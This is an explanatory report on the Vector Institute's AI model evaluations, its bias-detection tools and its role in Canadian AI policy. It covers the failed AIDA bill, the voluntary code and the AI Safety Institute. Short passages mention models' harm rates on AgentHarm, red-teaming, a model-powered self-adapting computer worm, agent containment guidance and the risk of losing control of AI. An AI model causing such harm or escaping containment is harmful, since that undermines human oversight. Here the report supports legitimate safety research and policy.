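Vector's scores are out of date because developers have replaced the models it tested and people now test agents differently. Scale Labs' software engineering tests run recent models inside purpose-built coding tools, the kind of scaffolding Vector's agent lacked. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% there on restructuring code, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67% on writing tests. These tasks differ from SWE-bench Verified, so the scores don't measure progress since Vector's study, but they are a better guide than Vector's for a company choosing a coding agent today.

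AgentHarm is still in use. Wizwand's *Malicious behavior measurement on AgentHarm Harmful*, a collection of published results, includes March 2026 entries that list GPT-5's harm rate as 6% or 11%, depending on the safety software around it. It lists GPT-4o's rate as 7% with such software, compared with the 50% that Vector measured. The methods differ, so this comparison is rough, but the large drop suggests that a company's own safeguards can matter as much as its choice of model.

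As of November 2026, the Vector Institute's AI engineering news page listed no second edition of the study. Deval Pandya, Vector's vice-president of AI engineering, told Hemmadi that the institute could not continuously test every new model and that he hoped other research organizations would share the work. Chen and Zhong have moved on to new safety evaluations, according to CIFAR's *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (2025).

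Large companies may have little need for the study. Hemmadi (2025), in *Big businesses are creating their own tests*, reported that the insurer Manulife compares models on 47 of its own uses, from customer service to risk assessment. Its chief AI officer, Jodie Wallis, said that public benchmarks "can actually lead you astray". RBC chose Cohere for most of its generative AI tools mainly because it could run the models on its own servers. Vector intended the study for smaller firms, which cannot afford to build tests like Manulife's.

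### HumaniBench and the meaning of fairness

Another Vector team, led by machine learning scientist Shaina Raza, studies bias, which the State of Evaluation study did not cover. In *HumaniBench*, Raza, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that accept both images and text. Thirteen were open, and the two closed ones were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The team collected about 1,500 news photographs from 2024. GPT-4o drafted captions, questions and labels for the age, gender, race, occupation and sport of the people shown. Ten experts, from fields including ethics and psychology, then corrected or rejected the drafts, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Translations and other variants brought the total to about 32,000 test items.

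The models had seven tasks. They answered open questions about a scene, identified individuals, chose from lists of answers, worked in 11 languages, marked the location of a person or object, wrote sympathetic captions for distressing scenes, and handled blurred or damaged images. When a task had no single correct answer, another AI model judged the response for qualities such as bias and empathy.

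No model did best at everything. GPT-4o led on questions about a scene, with 74.8% correct, but its score on the language task fell from 64.6% in English to 58.1% in Tamil. When the images were damaged, it kept 62% of its accuracy, while the open model LLaVA-v1.6 kept 78%. Race was the hardest attribute for the models, which averaged 59.8% for race and 66.9% for age on the scene questions.

The small open model Qwen2.5-7B ranked first for fairness and GPT-4o second, but on the scene questions the AI judge gave Qwen's answers a bias score of 9.3%, against 0.9% for GPT-4o. Both results can be right because Raza and colleagues define fairness as similar accuracy across groups and count biased language under ethics. A different definition of fairness could change the ranking. A newspaper that wants an AI system to write captions would probably care more about the biased language.

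Raza and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness in their method. They calibrated the AI judge on examples scored by experts but did not report how often the judge and the experts agreed, so the accuracy of its scores for bias and empathy is unknown. GPT-4o also helped to draft a test on which it came first overall. The human review reduces the risk that the questions favoured GPT-4o but cannot rule it out.

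The same question arises with *SONIC-O1*, a later benchmark for models that process sound and video. Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to draft annotations for 231 videos of real conversations, about 60 hours in all, and people checked every one. Gemini 3.0 Pro then came first, with 81.4% on multiple-choice questions against 65.7% for the best open model. It may well have come first even if Gemini had not drafted the annotations. More troubling, its success rate at finding when an event happens in a video was 40.9% for videos of Indigenous people but only 19.5% for videos of Black people. Those labels record how people looked to the annotators, not how they identify themselves.

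### How UnBias-Plus rewrites a text

Raza's team also builds tools to correct bias. The first, UnBIAS, classified a text as biased or not, picked out the biased terms and replaced them. The team later extended this work to a dataset of about 90,000 news articles with images. In *New multimodal dataset will help in the development of ethical AI systems*, the Vector Institute suggests using the dataset to ensure that AI "adheres to" Vector's principles. This suggestion is one of the few places where Vector's technical work refers to the principles directly.

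In June 2026 Vector released a successor, UnBias-Plus, which Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) describe in *UnBias-Plus*. The software puts the user's text into a prompt for a language model that the team has trained on examples of biased writing. The model returns a list of biased phrases, each with a type of bias, a severity score, an explanation and a neutral replacement. It also rewrites the whole text. The software then highlights each biased phrase in the original.

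The team tested two versions on 350 news samples, half of them biased, from a collection that the models had not seen in training. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Measure | Larger model (8B) | Smaller model (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed, according to the AI judge | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Share of known biased words found | 71% | 85% |
| Rate of fabricated content | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Median score for recognizing unbiased text (out of 5) | 5 | 2 |

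The smaller model catches more biased words than the larger one, but it often flags words that aren't biased. The larger model does this less often. By the judge's estimate, both leave about 40% of the bias in place. No human readers rated the rewrites, so it is unclear whether people would find them more neutral or whether they keep the original meaning.

One of Vector's examples gives reason to doubt the second point. On the tool's website, Vector offers "authoritative" as a neutral replacement for "bossy" in the sentence "The committee described the applicant as bossy". If the committee said "bossy", the new sentence is false. It also hides the committee's bias, which the applicant would need to know about to complain.

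### Who decides what is biased

People disagree about which words are biased, especially in politics, and UnBias-Plus covers political framing as well as race, gender and age. Radwan and colleagues call the tool a "bias review assistant" and want people to inspect, contest and revise its suggestions, noting that the same phrase can mean different things in different communities. The website also carries a warning that results are "indicative rather than definitive".

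This answer is sensible for an editor working on a single article, but less so for another use that Vector advertises. In its launch announcement, the Vector Institute (2026) said the tool could help remove biased language from AI training data "in seconds". Nobody can review millions of sentences at that speed, so in practice the model's training examples would determine what was treated as biased.

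Human review also leaves the decision with whoever runs the tool. McLauchlan (2026), in *Vector Institute launches open-source AI bias detector*, quotes Raza as saying that the people most harmed by biased language are often the last to know about it, such as a patient who never sees the assumptions in their clinical notes. A hospital could use UnBias-Plus to find and change that language, but the patient still would not see it. The tool's published test used only news writing. Radwan and colleagues say that the models need retraining for other fields, so a hospital would have to retrain and test them before trusting the tool with medical records.

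## The principles and Vector in Canadian AI policy

Governments sought advice from people at Vector before the principles existed. According to the Vector Institute's policy page, Ontario consulted Gillian Hadfield, a law professor on Vector's faculty, and Garth Gibson, a former Vector chief executive, about the province's framework for trustworthy AI in 2021. Vector researchers have also joined expert groups at the OECD, where Nicolas Papernot works on data and privacy and Graham Taylor on the future of AI. Most entries on the page describe work by individuals, such as sitting on a committee or helping to write a statement.

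This makes it hard to credit the principles with any particular policy. The clearest evidence would be a citation in a government document, but the principles are not cited in the voluntary code of conduct that the federal government launched in September 2023, the press release announcing it, or the national AI strategy of June 2026. When Vector appeared before a Senate committee in March 2026, it was Crisp, its own chief executive, who brought the principles up. Officials can use a document without citing it, though, so the timing and wording of each policy matter too.

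### A bill older than the principles

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Canada's first proposed law on the commercial use of AI. The government tabled it in June 2022, a year before Vector published the principles, as part of Bill C-27, which also contained two privacy acts. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of their "high-impact" systems and publish information about them, or face penalties. The bill left most of the details to future regulations.

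In autumn 2022 Vector discussed AIDA with companies, regulators and government representatives in its Managing AI Risk project. Vector's *Bill C-27 is a call to action* (2023) sets out their complaints. Participants found the definition of an AI system unclear and saw no criteria for deciding which systems were high-impact. The term "person responsible" seemed to include everyone who collected data for a system, wrote its code or used it, so it was unclear how duties were divided among them. Companies knew there would be penalties but not what the rules would be, which made further investment in AI hard to justify. Some participants also disliked the idea of a single federal authority both finding violations and imposing fines.

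The government planned to scale penalties to the size of the organization, but some participants thought the risk of a penalty would still scare investors away from start-ups. Large foreign companies could pay the fines or fight them in court. Some participants suggested splitting AIDA from the rest of the bill so that the privacy acts could pass while the government rewrote AIDA.

Vector calls government legislation "necessary" in its sixth principle. That is compatible with the complaints, most of which were requests for a clearer law. But Vector didn't say whether AIDA was the kind of law it meant, and a company could endorse the principle while opposing the only AI bill before Parliament.

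If anything, the debate over AIDA influenced the principles, since the Vector Institute drew on the same discussions for the principles' language on risk. One industry sponsor had wanted AIDA to use the OECD's definition of an AI system, which Vector later adopted. The sponsors' interest in rules that match Europe's also resembles the second principle's call for systems that work across jurisdictions. But Vector was borrowing from the OECD anyway, so it might have made the same choice without the sponsors.

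### Hadfield's case for passing the bill

On 6 November 2023, in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, Hadfield (2023) urged Parliament to enact AIDA "as soon as possible", although she thought it had critical flaws. The most serious was that it covered harm to individuals but not to whole systems, such as a financial market destabilized by trading algorithms.

She proposed a national registry of large AI models. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to tell the government in confidence about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. The registry would not impose other safety requirements at first, but officials would learn from it who was building the most powerful systems, and it could later support a licensing scheme.

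Hadfield also responded to the companies' main complaint. She wanted to keep the details in regulations because the government can change regulations faster than laws. But officials expected to need two years to write them, so she proposed temporary guidelines called "safe harbours", and organizations that followed them would not be liable for harm. A lender, for example, might qualify by showing that its model is equally accurate for a defined set of demographic groups. The government would then have to choose a measure of fairness, a choice Vector leaves to each company.

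Hadfield's other proposal was a market in regulation. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one of them. Competition should make the regulators efficient, but it could also make them lenient, since companies would choose and pay their own supervisors. Hadfield relied on government audits and the threat of losing a licence to prevent leniency.

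She wrote as a University of Toronto professor and a member of the federal advisory council on AI. Her covering letter, which summarizes all six recommendations, mentions neither Vector nor the principles. The registry resembles a demand in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which she had co-written a few weeks earlier. She was therefore a Vector researcher trying to influence the law with her own ideas.

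AIDA passed second reading in the House of Commons in April 2023 and went to committee, but it never became law. According to the AI Governance Tracker's *Minister Champagne launches Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative AI*, an unofficial timeline, the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Prorogation ends a session and any unfinished government bills.

### The voluntary code

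The government had meant the voluntary code to fill the gap until AIDA took effect. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, announced it on 27 September 2023 at the All In conference in Montréal. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023) called it a "critical bridge" to the law.

Vector signed the code almost immediately. *Key takeaways from the All In 2023 conference* (Richard, 2023), published on 10 October, includes a photograph of Cameron Schuler, a Vector vice-president, signing it alongside Champagne. This was probably on 27 or 28 September, the two days of the conference.

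An early November copy of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) lists 14 signatories and describes the measures as a step "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA. The later version lists 46 and no longer mentions AIDA.

The code applies to general-purpose generative AI and separates the duties of developers from those of "managers", the organizations that put a system into operation and run it. Each of its six intended outcomes has a rough counterpart in the principles.

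| Outcome in the code | Nearest Vector principle | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Accountability | Risk management procedures, staff training and third-party audits |
| Safety | Robust, secure and safe systems | Assessment of foreseeable misuse; guidance for the companies that use the system |
| Fairness and equity | Democratic values | Checks of training data and tests for biased output before release |
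| Transparency | Responsible disclosure | Published limitations, descriptions of training data, and ways to detect AI-generated content |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Robust, secure and safe systems | Monitoring for harmful uses and a database of reported incidents |
| Validity and robustness | Robust, secure and safe systems | Red-teaming, cybersecurity assessments and benchmarking |

The extra detail makes compliance with the code much easier to check. A journalist could ask a developer whether it keeps an incident database, who audited its system before release, and what weaknesses its red team found by deliberately attacking the system. The principles give no basis for such specific questions.

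Only developers of systems for public use have to arrange third-party audits, and only developers have to keep the incident database. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model must monitor it for harm but need not do either. The code sets no penalties. It also omits the principles' refusals to build autonomous weapons and manipulative systems, their right to challenge an outcome, and their separate commitment to privacy.

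The overlap is weak evidence that officials borrowed from Vector, because accountability, transparency and robustness are also OECD headings. The government credited a consultation that included its advisory council on AI. Hadfield belonged to that council by November 2023, so Vector may have had some influence through her, but the announcement doesn't show who contributed what. At the conference, Schuler treated the two documents as separate but said they shared the next challenge, which was how to implement "things like the code of conduct or our trust and safety principles".

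Signing placed little burden on Vector, because it mostly produces research and specialized tools, and the strictest duties fall on developers of general-purpose systems. Cohere, which builds such systems, also signed. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which made most of the models in Vector's 2025 tests, are not among the signatories.

### Researchers at the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Vector has a more formal role in the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body for AI safety research, which the government launched on 12 November 2024. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) explained that the government divided the research in two. The National Research Council, a federal agency, works on government priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR received $27 million to run a separate research program with universities and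 the three national AI institutes, including Vector. Each of the three has a representative on the council that guides CIFAR's program.

Tony Gaffney, then Vector's chief executive, said the institute looked forward to contributing its researchers' expertise. The program's first guide for choosing research topics was the international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio of Mila. That is a sensible choice, because the report surveys the evidence on risks, while the principles list commitments for organizations.

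Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto and Vector, directs the CIFAR program with Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Mila. The program put $2.4 million into 12 projects in its first year, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). The projects highlighted in the program's 2025 report include Vector's test of 11 AI models. This gives Vector's technical work a place in federal safety research that the principles lack.

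Davidson describes that work too generously. He says the study assessed the models "to ensure they are safe for high-stakes environments", but most of its benchmarks measured ability rather than safety. The study also began before the Canadian AI Safety Institute existed, so the program cannot have prompted the work, though it may have supported it. Two of the three projects Davidson names come from the co-directors' own institutes. That may be unavoidable in a field this small, but it is a good reason to publish how the program selects projects.

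In late 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute also published guidance by University of Toronto and Vector researchers on AI agents, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*.

### Papernot's argument for testing before release

Papernot wants outsiders to examine powerful models before companies release them. In a September 2026 interview, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, he argued that people outside a company cannot tell whether a system is safe if they cannot see what it does. For now, he said, "we're relying on trust instead of proof". Cryptography could in theory let a company prove facts about a model without revealing trade secrets, but it still takes too many resources to use at scale.

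Papernot thinks universities could fill the gap. They could test models in contained environments, try to break their safeguards and publish the results. Companies would gain credibility that they can't give themselves, and governments could use the findings without appearing to interfere. Papernot's lab had shown in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. After a careful review, the team published the finding to give defenders time to prepare.

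That example supports his case for outside research, but it also shows the limits of working alone. Although anyone can study a free model, a university can test an unreleased one only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. Vector tested models that were already on the market. The voluntary code calls for third-party audits before release, but the largest US developers haven't signed it. With Hadfield's registry, the government would at least have known which models existed.

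### Trust, computing power and the senators' questions

Vector's leaders put more emphasis on adoption when they spoke to Parliament in spring 2026. On 25 March Crisp told the Senate's social affairs committee that Canada's slow adoption of AI was "fundamentally a trust problem". She cited research in which 69% of regular users trusted AI, compared with 5% of non-users, and recommended teaching AI literacy in schools across the country. Alan Veerman, Vector's chief operations and finance officer, gave the same figures to the House of Commons industry committee on 13 April.

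People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so the figures don't show that using AI makes people trust it. Crisp offered a different explanation when a senator asked whether weak governance was to blame. She said banks adopted AI early partly because their statistical models had been under scrutiny for decades and they already had ways to govern them. If so, oversight helps adoption, and an AI literacy course can't replace that oversight.

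Both witnesses also called for more computing capacity. The federal government had promised $2 billion for it in 2024, but Crisp said the plan was two years behind schedule. The price of some equipment Vector wanted had risen 30% in about three months. She warned that without faster progress, researchers would leave for better-equipped institutions and start-ups would grow in the United States instead.

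Several senators were more concerned about safety. Marilou McPhedran asked whether the witnesses were assuming that the benefits would arrive and the risks would stay manageable, and what it would mean for the country if they were wrong. Crisp replied that she assumed there would be governance and human oversight. She said there would be major risks "if we take our hands off the steering wheel", but she didn't believe anyone was suggesting that. Her reply addresses careless policy but not the possibility that people try to keep control and fail, which Geoffrey Hinton, Vector's adviser, had warned about.

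Victor Boudreau then asked whether government could keep up with the industry at all. Crisp said Canada should start with its privacy laws and balance safeguards with innovation. Earlier in the session, she had said the bigger risk for Canada was being left behind. She did not ask for a new AI law, although the sixth principle says legislation is necessary.

Veerman told MPs that Vector's business partners were rarely against regulation but wanted clear rules, and that Bill C-27 had set out penalties without providing them. Companies had made the same complaint in autumn 2022. He added that Canada was too small to set a global standard, so its rules had to be compatible with those elsewhere. He said Vector was "not necessarily sure" what the rules should be.

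### What AI for All gives Vector

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the new national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. It includes much of what Vector had asked for. Crisp had asked senators for more CIFAR-funded research chairs and more help for small businesses adopting AI. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, commits the government to increasing the chairs from 130 to nearly 200, spending $500 million on regional programs for AI adoption and commercialization, and providing another $700 million in computing capacity for smaller companies. Vector can't claim sole credit, since the government received more than 11,000 submissions and Amii's representative had backed Crisp's requests.

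In the strategy, the government presents Vector mainly as a source of research and new companies. It praises Parvin Mousavi, a Vector professor who uses machine learning to detect cancer and guide surgeons, and calls on the national institutes to turn more discoveries into Canadian businesses. Vector does not appear in the chapter on protecting Canadians from AI. For safety research, the government singles out LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montréal in 2025. It also cites the Montréal Declaration, which is older and more detailed than Vector's principles, as an example of Canadian leadership in AI governance, but does not cite Vector's principles.

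The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets $50 million to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models openly. This is the same amount the government announced for AI safety in April 2024, and one-fourteenth of the new money for small companies' computing. BetaKit put the combined commitments to the safety institute and the three national institutes at over $200 million.

The government also plans a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. Several Vector researchers worked on a 2024 report that urged governments to set clear objectives for AI certification, so they may have had some influence on the plan, though the strategy doesn't give a source for the idea. The principles would be of little help in running the program because they don't include the pass mark a certifier needs.

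In *Vector welcomes Canada's AI Strategy*, published on 9 June 2026, the Vector Institute described the strategy's launch as a moment it had been "diligently working towards" and said the strategy brought together strengths that Canada already had. At the launch, Vector introduced Carney and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, to three start-ups from its FastLane program.

Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reported that Conservatives and independent experts found the 50-page document "very short on details". The criticism was general, but it applies to the safety measures too. The government gives no criteria or start date for the certification program. It promises new privacy and online safety laws but no replacement for AIDA. It will pay the Canadian AI Safety Institute to evaluate models, but it doesn't say that developers must hand them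 over before release, so the testing that Papernot wants would still depend on the developers' consent.
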